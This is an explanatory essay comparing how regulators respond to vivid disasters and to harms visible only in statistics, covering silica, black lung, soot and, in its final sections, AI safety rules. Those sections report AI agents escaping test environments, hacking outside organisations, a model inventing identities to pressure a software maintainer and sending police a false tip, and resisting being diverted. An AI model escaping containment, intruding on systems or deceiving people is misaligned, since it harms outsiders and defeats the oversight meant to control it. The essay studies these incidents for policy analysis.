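Larger studies avoid relying on a few memorable measures by covering hundreds. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected cost estimates for 587 measures and divided each measure's cost by the years of life it would save. The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000 in 1993 dollars, but results ranged from net savings to costs of billions of dollars. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for measures against injuries and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances.

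| American regulator | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | $23,000 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | $68,000 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $78,000 |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | $88,000 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | $7,600,000 |

Tengs and John Graham then studied the 185 measures for which they had national data. In 1996 they estimated that the United States was spending $21.4 billion a year on these measures and preventing 56,700 deaths, and that spending the same money where it saved the most lives would prevent another 60,200.

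Politicians and commentators cited the 60,000 as deaths caused by irrational regulation. Lisa Heinzerling and Frank Ackerman objected in 2002 that most of the environmental measures in the data had never taken effect, so those expensive proposals had diverted no money. Most of the 60,000 were lives that Americans could have saved by making fuller use of cheap measures. Repealing a costly pollution rule would not pay for those measures, because the factory owner who saved the money would have no reason to spend it on vaccinations. Counting only years of life also leaves out nonfatal illness and damage to wildlife, which some of the pollution rules were meant to prevent.

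These studies show that the cost of saving a life varied enormously, but they don't record which rules followed a disaster. The FAA, which often writes rules after crashes, had the lowest median cost of the five agencies, though that median is based on only a handful of measures. Many of the most expensive measures targeted chemicals that cause cancer years after exposure, so no single accident could have prompted them. Dread may have raised spending on both crashes and carcinogens, but the data give no reason to think that rules made after disasters are worse value than others.

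### Disasters that change little

Many disasters lead to no effective rule. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) collects ten case studies of how governments in the United States, Europe and Japan responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Some responses were cosmetic and hid inaction. Others made companies disclose more, changed their financial incentives, tightened standards or reorganised the regulators. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener, 2014), slides from an earlier stage of the project, lists features of a crisis that may affect the response, such as its severity, its surprise, and whether people can identify a victim or a villain.

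The same event can lead to different responses. After Fukushima, Germany closed reactors, Japan replaced its regulator, and American regulators ordered plants to keep portable pumps and generators ready in case a disaster disabled the installed ones. The American measure addressed the way the Japanese plant had failed and let American reactors keep running.

A large reorganisation can still miss the cause of a disaster. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the American government broke up the agency that both collected oil revenue and oversaw safety, because critics believed that collecting revenue had corrupted its safety oversight. Christopher Carrigan, who contributed to *Policy Shock*, has argued that combining these tasks explains much less of the agency's failure than those critics thought.

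In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Thomas Birkland looked for evidence that legislators had learned from disasters in several fields, including aviation security, earthquakes and hurricanes. He examined whether an event brought a problem more attention, whether people then discussed its causes and possible remedies, and whether a new policy drew on that discussion. The process often stopped early. Hurricanes repeatedly led to hearings about relief money, with much less discussion of where and how people should build. Earthquakes led to more work on prevention, partly because seismologists and engineers had organised to press for it between disasters.

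Birkland also warned that a new policy doesn't prove that anyone has learned, since legislators can copy a fashionable idea or adopt whatever idea is available. In a 2009 article he criticised the "lessons learned" reports that agencies publish after disasters. Officials often write them before anyone could know whether the lessons are right, and few people check later whether anyone applied them. Such reports can reassure the public that somebody has dealt with the problem, and so make real reform less likely.

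### What lists of famous cases leave out

Balleisen and colleagues acknowledge in *Recalibrating risk*, their concluding chapter, that they mostly chose crises that were followed by some change. These cases suit their aim of explaining why the changes differed, but can't show how often a crisis leads to reform. They mention that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have changed little, and that no crisis prompted the American programme to reduce acid rain, a major reform adopted in 1990.

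Lists that critics and defenders compile are more misleading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that of 100 disasters, 60 lead to no new rule, 30 to sensible rules that soon seem too ordinary to mention, and 10 to bad rules that people argue about for decades. Only a quarter of the 40 rules are bad, and the most common failure is doing nothing, but a critic who collects the famous rules will find that all of them are bad. Real lists also leave out the disasters that led to no rule and the sensible rules that people stopped mentioning. A defender who collects celebrated reforms will overestimate how many rules are good.

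Timing adds another bias, because legislators tend to act after a run of accidents that is usually due partly to bad luck. The next few years will probably be better whatever they do. Perkinson lists four crashes between 2004 and 2009 that led to the 1,500-hour rule. Some improvement after those crashes would have been likely even if Congress had done nothing.

A fairer sample would include every accident above a fixed level of severity and what regulators did after each one. The NTSB's files come close to this for American aviation, because the agency investigates crashes whether or not they make the news. The NTSB says that agencies and companies have adopted about four in five of the recommendations it sent them, which suggests that much of the rule-making after accidents is routine work the public never hears about. The famous cases show that rules can be excessive, misdirected or overdue,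 but not how often. To find out what share of the NTSB's recommendations were excessive or misdirected, researchers would still have to estimate the cost and effect of each one, as the FAA did for the 1,500-hour requirement.

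## Why do harms seen only in statistics wait so long for a rule?

The NTSB investigates every airline crash and tells regulators what to change. Nobody does the same for a stonemason who dies of lung disease at 61. Researchers can see the danger only by comparing thousands of such deaths with records of how much dust people breathed. Even then a rule can take decades. In 1974 an American federal institute recommended a stricter limit on silica dust, but the regulator didn't adopt it until 2016.

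### Nobody in particular to save

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished an individual life from a statistical one. He thought that if a six-year-old girl needed an expensive operation to live until Christmas, a great many strangers would mail small change to help her. But he expected few of them to give anything if they heard that, without a new sales tax, hospitals would decline and slightly more patients would die.

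This is hard to test, because a particular girl has an age and a story, and donors may be responding to those. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, removed such details. In their laboratory study, everyone received some money and a number, and some people then lost their money. Those who kept theirs could give part of it to someone who had lost theirs. Some givers decided how much to give after the recipient's number had been drawn, and others decided before. Neither group knew anything else about the recipient, but those who decided after the draw gave significantly more. In a second study, people gave more to a housing charity when it had already selected a family from a list than when it was about to select one from the same list.

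Later research suggests that the general effect is weak. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 results in 2016 and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's willingness to help. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues used about a thousand people to repeat a well-known experiment comparing responses to a named child with responses to statistics about hunger. They found no difference.

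Evidence about professionals is more relevant to regulators. *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity* describes a 1990 study by Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky in which doctors were more likely to recommend an extra cheap test or an in-person visit when they considered one patient than when they set a policy for patients in general. Regulators always set policy for people in general. Still, a modest difference in sympathy can't explain a forty-year delay.

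### No proof in any single case

Suppose that dust raises the rate of lung cancer by 30 percent. In a workforce where 100 people would have developed the disease anyway, 130 do. The dust caused 30 of the cancers, but no doctor can say which 30, and the chance that it caused any given one is about 23 percent. A court that asked whether dust more likely than not caused each cancer would reject all 130 claims on these figures alone. Families and courts face a similar difficulty when someone's mental health deteriorates after long conversations with a chatbot.

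Employers who never have to pay for harm that shows up only in statistics have less reason to prevent it, so a rule matters more here than for accidents with an obvious cause. But the people a rule would help have little reason to campaign for it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which covers most American workplaces, estimated that its silica rule would protect about 2.3 million workers and prevent 642 deaths a year. The average worker would therefore have about a 1 in 3,600 chance of being saved by the rule each year. The companies that would pay for the rule know roughly what it will cost them and already have trade associations to argue their case.

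### Forty-two years for silica

Silica is a mineral in sand and most rock, and workers who cut or drill it can breathe in dust that scars their lungs. In 1930 contractors began driving a tunnel through sandstone at Hawks Nest, West Virginia. According to KFF Health News' *Black Lung Disease Remains a Threat*, more than 750 of some 3,000 workers died from the dust. Many fell ill after leaving the site, which made the disaster harder to see as it happened. Congress held hearings in 1936 but set no national limit on the dust.

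When OSHA opened in 1971, it adopted older limits of roughly 100 micrograms of silica per cubic metre of air in factories and 250 on building sites. In 1974 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), its research counterpart, recommended 50. OSHA announced that it was considering a new limit, then dropped the effort. As Weaver notes in *GAO to OSHA*, it started again in 1997. That year, the World Health Organization's cancer agency published its finding that silica dust at work causes lung cancer. OSHA consulted small businesses in 2003 and sent a draft to the White House in February 2011. The review there should have taken about three months but took two and a half years. OSHA published the final rule in March 2016.

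OSHA expected the rule to prevent 642 deaths a year: 325 from silicosis and similar lung diseases, 193 from kidney disease and 124 from lung cancer. It estimated the cost at about $1 billion a year, or $1.6 million per death prevented. The cost per death prevented is similar for automatic braking in cars and about a hundred times higher for automatic brakes on trains, which Congress ordered within five weeks of a collision.

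Construction companies estimated that the rule would cost their industry about $5 billion a year. Even that would be only about $8 million per death prevented, if OSHA's estimate of prevented deaths was right. Opponents had a better argument from death certificates, which recorded over 1,000 silicosis deaths a year in the late 1960s and under 200 by the 2000s. They said that if the old limits had achieved this, OSHA should enforce them instead of writing new ones. OSHA replied that doctors often miss silicosis and that these counts leave out deaths from cancer and kidney disease caused by silica. A federal appeals court rejected the industry's challenge in 2017.

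### What slows the regulator

Silica was an extreme case, but other workplace standards are slow too. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that the standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took from 15 months to 19 years to develop and issue, averaging more than seven years. More than a quarter took over ten years, according to a statement to the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour law. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that OSHA took about 50 percent longer than the EPA. Officials and experts told the GAO that the causes included added procedures, changing priorities and the standard of proof courts require.

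The Supreme Court set much of that standard in 1980. OSHA had cut the limit for benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. The court threw out the new limit because OSHA had not shown that the old one left workers at significant risk. The leading opinion suggested that a risk of 1 in 1,000 could count as significant. OSHA did not restore the stricter limit until 1987. In 1989 it tried to save time by setting limits for 428 substances at once, but in 1992 another court struck them all down because OSHA had not justified each one.

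A requirement of this kind is sensible because it stops an agency from imposing large costs based on a guess, but silica met it by a wide margin. OSHA estimated that of 1,000 people who worked for 45 years at the old factory limit, 85 would die of silicosis or a related disease, compared with 44 at the new limit. The risk at the old limit was 85 times the level the court had suggested could be significant.

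A vivid disaster doesn't necessarily speed OSHA up either. In 2006 federal investigators recommended a rule against explosions of combustible dust, which forms in sugar refineries and metalworks. Two years later an explosion at a sugar refinery in Georgia killed 14 workers, and dust explosions at another plant killed five more, according to the statement to the Senate committee. OSHA still had no rule in 2012, and in 2017 it abandoned the attempt. The procedures slow down rules whether they are prompted by disasters or by statistics. Congress can bypass them after a disaster by writing the rule itself, as it did for pilots and trains, but it seldom does so for a harm that shows only in statistics.

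Deadlines appear to speed up rulemaking. Congress had set one for 9 of the 58 standards that the GAO examined, and OSHA finished those in about half the usual time, according to Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking*. Congress may have chosen rules that were easier to write, so the deadlines probably don't explain the whole difference.

### The miners' rule

OSHA's standard doesn't cover mines, which have their own regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). Coal miners got their first strong protection against dust partly because of an explosion. In November 1968 a blast at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men, and the safety law that Congress passed the next year also limited coal dust. At the time, as many as one in three long-serving miners had black lung, a disease caused by coal and silica dust. By 1999 the rate was below one in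 ten. The law's supporters used the attention from the disaster to also address a disease that killed more slowly but killed more miners, which is a strong argument for using disasters this way.

The disease then returned. As miners exhaust the easier seams, they cut through more sandstone and breathe more silica. In August 2026 NIOSH reported black lung in almost a third of central Appalachian miners with at least 25 years underground, up from a fifth in 2018, according to KFF Health News. In 2024 MSHA had adopted the 50-microgram limit, half the previous one, and estimated it would prevent about 1,070 deaths over sixty years.

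Mine operators have not yet had to follow the rule. A federal appeals court suspended it on 11 April 2025, three days before coal mines had to comply, and MSHA continues to enforce the older limits. In November 2026 the agency proposed a revision that would keep the new limit but change how inspectors enforce it. WKYU's *Federal mine regulators move to loosen a major black lung safety rule* (2026) explains that companies could decide how often to test instead of having to test every quarter. MSHA would fine them only when its own samples exceeded the limit by 21 percent, which allows about 60 micrograms.

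MSHA expects the revision to save operators $28.7 million a year. At $10 million per life, three additional deaths a year would cancel out that saving. The 2024 estimate is about 18 deaths prevented a year, so the revision is worthwhile only if it keeps more than four fifths of that benefit, which seems optimistic. Sisk's *Black Lung Activists Hope That 'Reforms Are Imminent'* cites an analysis by the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center, which represents miners, that MSHA samples only half of active coal mines for silica and that 17 percent of those it samples exceed the new limit. Less testing would also give researchers fewer of the exposure measurements they would need to show that the rule was too weak.

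### Soot, where the numbers won

Statistical evidence has led to much larger changes in the American limit on fine particles. These particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come mostly from burning fuel, and death certificates hardly ever list them as a cause. In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues reported on 8,111 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The estimates of deaths from German coal are based on similar studies.

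The EPA set its first limit in 1997, at an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Industry groups distrusted the research and demanded the data. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and carmakers fund, had independent researchers reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they confirmed the result. The EPA lowered the limit to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024. By then, large studies in the United States, Canada and Europe had found higher death rates even below 12, as the American Lung Association's *State of the Air 2026* (2026) describes. The EPA estimated that the latest cut would save 4,500 lives a year and bring $77 in health benefits for every dollar of cost, according to The Allegheny Front's *What a court ruling on upholding a Biden-era air quality standard means* (2026).

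The law helped too. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its limits every five years, and courts have held that the agency may not consider cost when it sets them. OSHA has no such schedule and has to show that each industry can afford to comply. But the EPA only has to review the evidence, and it can then leave a limit unchanged, as it did in 2020 under the first Trump administration, when it kept the limit at 12. The 2024 cut came from an extra review outside the five-year schedule.

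In November 2025, under the second Trump administration, the EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down its own new limit, arguing that the extra review had been too narrow. The court refused on 26 June 2026. As Vargas (2026) explains in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, the judges held that requiring a full review every time would stop the agency from responding promptly to new science. In July another court gave the EPA until February 2027 to name the areas that violate the limit. The agency appealed, but on 2 October it published the list it intends to adopt, according to EPA's *Particle Pollution Designations for the 2024 Revised Annual PM2.5 NAAQS*. The limit is still law, but states don't have to plan how to meet it until the EPA finalizes the list.

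Business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court in August to hear the case. *Amicus Brief*, by Shapiro and Burrus, supports them and argues that many places can't comply because wildfires account for 44 percent of the pollution nationwide. The EPA can leave out readings from days when a wildfire raised the level, though states complain about the paperwork. The complaint that the agency ignored costs has more merit as a general principle than in this case, because even a tenth of the benefits the EPA estimated would be more than seven times the costs.

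### Would acting sooner bring false alarms?

Silica and soot are easy to remember because both turned out to be as dangerous as the early studies suggested. A regulator who acted on every early warning would also restrict harmless things.

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a collection of cases, such as asbestos, in which governments ignored good evidence for too long. Critics complained that it left out false alarms. For the second volume, in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms, which Hansen and other colleagues had gathered from published claims and interviews with experts on regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated as a precaution and the regulation later proved unnecessary.

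Hansen and Tickner judged that four of the 88 cases were false alarms that had led to needless precautions. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and several hundred of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder. Regulators acted against the sweetener saccharin because it caused tumours in rats, but scientists later found that the process behind those tumours does not apply to people. The other two cases were restrictions on irradiated food and precautions against a second year of a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner judged that most of the remaining 84 were real risks, open questions, alarms that had led to no regulation, or cases where reducing one risk had increased another.

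Four out of 88 is not the false alarm rate of precautionary rules, because the 88 are only alleged false alarms, and nobody knows how many rules they were drawn from or how many needless rules escaped notice. The classification also favours precaution, which Tickner had long advocated, because it doesn't count open questions as false alarms. A rule against a harmless chemical can therefore stay off the list for as long as scientists disagree. But many of the allegations came from opponents of precaution, who had every reason to pick their strongest cases, so it is telling that so few held up.

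None of the four alarms began with a count of people harmed. The swine flu programme followed the death of one young soldier and was strongly influenced by memories of the 1918 pandemic, and the maize scare followed a disastrous harvest in 1970. The review therefore gives little reason to think that statistics are especially likely to cause false alarms, but it can't show that they are reliable.

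The record in medical research is more worrying. In 2005 John Ioannidis compared highly cited studies of treatments with later research, which had contradicted or substantially weakened the results of 9 of 39 randomised trials and 5 of 6 studies without random assignment. Evidence about dust and soot also comes from studies without random assignment, because nobody can assign people at random to breathe them for decades.

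Simple arithmetic shows how much a second study can help. Suppose researchers test 100 suspected hazards, 10 of which are real. Each study detects a real hazard 80 percent of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 5 percent of the time.

| Regulators act after | Real hazards found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive study | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
| Two positive studies out of two | 6.4 | 0.2 | 3% |

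The second study removes nearly all the false alarms and misses fewer than two more real hazards. This works only if the studies' errors are independent. If the people who breathe the dust also smoke more, and neither study adjusts for smoking, both will be wrong in the same way. The evidence on soot is convincing partly because researchers found similar results in different countries and others checked the original data.

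### When the numbers are enough

How sure a regulator needs to be depends on what the rule costs and how much harm it would prevent. OSHA expected its silica rule to prevent 642 deaths a year, a benefit of $6.4 billion at $10 million per life, against a cost of about $1 billion a year. Even assuming the rule would have no benefit if OSHA's estimate was wrong, it was worth having if there was a one in six chance that the estimate was right. For the limit on soot, a one in 77 chance would be enough. A ban that costs nearly as much as the harm it might prevent needs much stronger evidence.

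Waiting for another study makes sense when its result could change the decision and the harm in the meantime is small. One surprising study usually justifies measuring exposure, repeating the work and taking precautions that are easy to withdraw. The case for a binding limit is strong once independent groups find the same harm with different methods, the harm rises with exposure, and the rule's benefits would exceed its costs even at the low end of their estimates.

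Silica met these conditions by 1997 at the latest. In 1974 nobody seriously doubted that the dust caused silicosis, and the dispute was over how much of it was safe. By 1997 there was also good evidence that it caused lung cancer. OSHA took another 19 years to issue a rule. If a rule in 1997 would have prevented as many deaths a year as OSHA later estimated, about 12,000 people will eventually have died because of that delay alone.

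## What has driven the tightening of AI safety rules so far?

AI systems have been in wide use for only a few years, so no AI rule has been delayed as long as the one on silica. Companies and governments have tightened safety rules in three areas: automated driving, chatbots that people confide in when they are distressed, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In all three, a vivid case came before the tightening. Tesla's Autopilot is the only case in which a regulator collected a large body of data before acting.

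### Robotaxis and Autopilot

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless cars.

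The department said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented what happened by showing officials video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this but later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. It never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Cruise's cars had driven roughly five million miles without a driver. One such crash in that distance is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one per 200 million miles to one per 900,000, so it was very weak evidence about whether robotaxis were more dangerous than people. The crash also exposed a fault in the software, which had misjudged where the car hit the woman. Cruise estimated that without a fix, a similar crash could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and it updated 950 cars. The fault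 alone would hardly have justified taking the whole fleet off the road. The false report is a better reason, because a regulator that depends on a company's own reports can't supervise the company if they are unreliable.

Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA closed its inquiry within a year without finding a defect. The NTSB recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for and find better ways to check that drivers are paying attention. NHTSA opened a broad investigation only in August 2021, after 11 crashes at places where emergency crews were working.

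Engineers at the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, eventually reviewed 956 Tesla crashes and set aside about half, often because there was too little information. In 211 of the rest, the Tesla ran into something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. The engineers had enough detail on 109 crashes to judge when the hazard came into view, and in 59 of those it had been visible for at least five seconds. At least 13 fatal crashes involved drivers misusing Autopilot in ways Tesla could have foreseen. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, and sent them software with more warnings.

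California acted on one crash in 22 days, while NHTSA took 28 months to act on hundreds of crashes and got a milder remedy. The vividness of the California crash may explain some of this difference, but the regulators' legal powers probably explain more. California requires a permit for driverless cars, and officials can suspend the permit immediately if they think the public is at risk. A carmaker needs no permit to sell driver assistance, so NHTSA has to build a case that the product is defective.

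The Autopilot recall also relied less on statistics than you might expect from the number of crashes. Nobody outside Tesla had a good measure of how far people drove with Autopilot on each kind of road, so the engineers couldn't calculate a reliable crash rate. Instead, they reviewed the crashes one by one and kept finding drivers who weren't watching the road.

The fix may not have been enough. By April 2024 NHTSA knew of 20 crashes involving cars with the new software, and it opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. In December 2025 a California judge found that the name "Autopilot" misled buyers, and Tesla stopped offering the feature on new American cars the next month. In March 2026 NHTSA stepped up a separate investigation into how Tesla's more advanced software performs in poor visibility.

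Regulators dealt with a more recent problem faster by combining the two kinds of evidence. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a robotaxi run by Waymo, Google's sister company, driving around a stopped school bus. The video drew officials' attention, and NHTSA opened an inquiry. The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, then reported 19 similar violations since the start of the school year, which showed that the Atlanta incident was not an isolated case. Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars in December, though no child had been hurt in any of these incidents.

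### Chatbots and people in distress

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November, four of them over suicides.

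The companies responded quickly. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls a month later. Character.AI barred people under 18 from open-ended chats in November. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

Researchers had published relevant data before the Raines sued, but it led to no rule. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported on a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the loneliness heavy use had caused, because lonelier people may also have used ChatGPT more.

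OpenAI first published figures on users in distress on 27 October 2025, in a post called *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The last column below shows the post's percentages as numbers of users, based on the 800 million weekly users the company claimed that month.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
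| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some news reports merged these categories, but they measure different things, and adding them up could count the same person more than once. OpenAI also warned that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in method could alter the figures considerably.

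The figures measure how many distressed people talk to ChatGPT, not how many it harms. The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect on them. A few lawsuits can't show whether the real number is higher. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by just 1 percent, it would cause 720 more deaths a year, and doctors and courts couldn't identify most of them. A 1 percent decrease, because some users found comfort or took its advice to call for help, would also go unnoticed.

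Researchers could learn more by comparing people who happened to use different versions of the model, since some versions handled these conversations much better than others. Only OpenAI has the data to do this well. It tightened its own specification by adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests that new models go through before release.

State laws mostly came before OpenAI published its figures. In May 2025 New York became the first state to require companies that run companion chatbots to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. California's governor signed a similar law, which Garcia had campaigned for, on 13 October, two weeks before the figures came out. That law also requires chatbots to remind children every three hours to take a break, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. Washington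 State adopted a companion chatbot law in 2026.

It is unclear how much such a law would have helped Adam Raine. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, so a duty to refer users to crisis services would have changed little. His parents complain that ChatGPT also kept discussing suicide with him, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages but nobody stepped in. California's law requires companies to have a protocol for preventing harmful content about suicide, but lets them decide most of what it contains. OpenAI's work on long conversations, which no state had required, addresses the failure his parents describe more directly.

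From July 2027, companies must also tell California each year how many crisis referrals they made, so a law passed partly in response to individual deaths will produce statistics. But the law doesn't require companies to report how many users they have, and without that number officials won't be able to tell whether an increase in referrals means more distress, better detection or just more users.

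### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated computer environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards on the agents because they were supposed to be confined. METR, a research organisation that investigated the breach, counted about 700 agents that took part. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it about a week before OpenAI said its agents were responsible, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

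Companies then searched their records, and outsiders searched too. Some of what they found had happened before the breach.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the public learned of it | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents post about 18,000 messages on a German developers' website | May | September | A published report |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies during a test | May | 18 September | Google confirmed it when a newspaper asked |
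| Agents, possibly OpenAI's, try to hack Canada's national archive | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September | Transluce, a research lab |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian health statistics website | 18 June | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| An Anthropic model sends police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic |

The Brussels Times reported the German incident in *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, and the Associated Press reported the others. If companies had found and reported the May incidents at the time, others would have had about two months to check their own tests before the breach. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) adds that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the Australian intrusion to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox.

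In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026), an executive at a company that sells security products, counts about 30 incidents that four companies disclosed between July and October. Roughly half affected outsiders. Nobody knows how many test runs those incidents came from, so the count can't show how often agents misbehave. The incidents also aren't independent, so one contractor's mistake can look like separate warnings about several companies' models. A testing firm called Irregular ran the tests in which both Meta's and Google's models hacked other companies, and it said that Meta's case involved a test environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed.

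Two counts of incidents do include the total number of runs. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had hacked outside organisations, or about one in 47,000. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the agents took 19 such actions in those runs and that investigators found no resulting harm. In one case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to put pressure on its maintainer, who refused.

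The institute's rate is nearly 4,000 times Anthropic's, mainly because the two counts measured different things under different conditions. The institute let its agents use the internet and switched off some safeguards to test what the agents could do. It also counted every unauthorised action, while Anthropic's three cases were successful intrusions. Neither figure measures how often an ordinary customer's agent will misbehave. The institute's sample is also small, so a true rate between 4 and 15 percent would fit its result if the runs were independent.

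Anthropic found that its model Mythos 5 had invented the identities. Its review also found that the model was hard to divert from the attack even after being told that it was dealing with real people, which is more worrying than the rate. A better barrier around the test would have protected the maintainer, but it would not have changed how the model behaved once outside.

### What companies and governments did next

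According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, and the company then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. On 28 September it said it was delaying a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of unauthorised behaviour in tests.

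The next day President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which the companies promise internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The controls are meant to prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to computer systems, so the accord addresses what went wrong in July. But it is voluntary and provides no common auditor or method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so a company can keep its promise while choosing an easy test and a lenient auditor.

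On 16 October the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent breaks the limits on its task without anyone telling it to. The agencies advise companies to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that the agents are contained before work resumes, and notify the government.

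NIST had started work on the practices before the breach. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces them to a White House plan of July 2025. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that more than 400 people discussed the subject at a workshop on 14 May, two months before the breach. The workshop covered attacks on AI systems and misuse as well as unintended actions. The breach probably helps explain why the October practices concentrate on agents that escape control during training and testing.

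Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had also introduced a bill before the breach, in September 2025, that would make developers submit advanced models to federal tests, including tests for loss of control. Four months after the breach, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report such incidents, and no incident that had clearly met the definitions in state laws. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, cites a *Financial Times* report that Democrats won both chambers in November partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. Their win may help bills of this kind.

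The European Union's AI Office gained the power to enforce rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, a date set in law two years earlier. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. The office asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models already on the market.

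In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) and *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (Punto Informatico) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. But in November the commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, said that the office starts with requests for information and could still open investigations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Lawyers dispute whether the law covers models that are still in testing.

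On 6 November the office sent the two companies further questions. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* lists them: how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed. The office was trying to assemble a count of incidents that would have been useful before July. Virkkunen said the companies had filed reports but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

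### Publicity or precursor?

It is reasonable to see these responses as a reaction to publicity. Agents had already broken into other organisations' systems in May and June, but governments did little until a famous company announced a break-in involving hundreds of agents. Most of the known attacks exposed no personal data. Industry critics blame careless security at the companies that ran the tests. If they are right, the remedy is better test environments and perhaps nothing more. The British institute's result could also support this view, since its agents caused no known harm even with some safeguards off.

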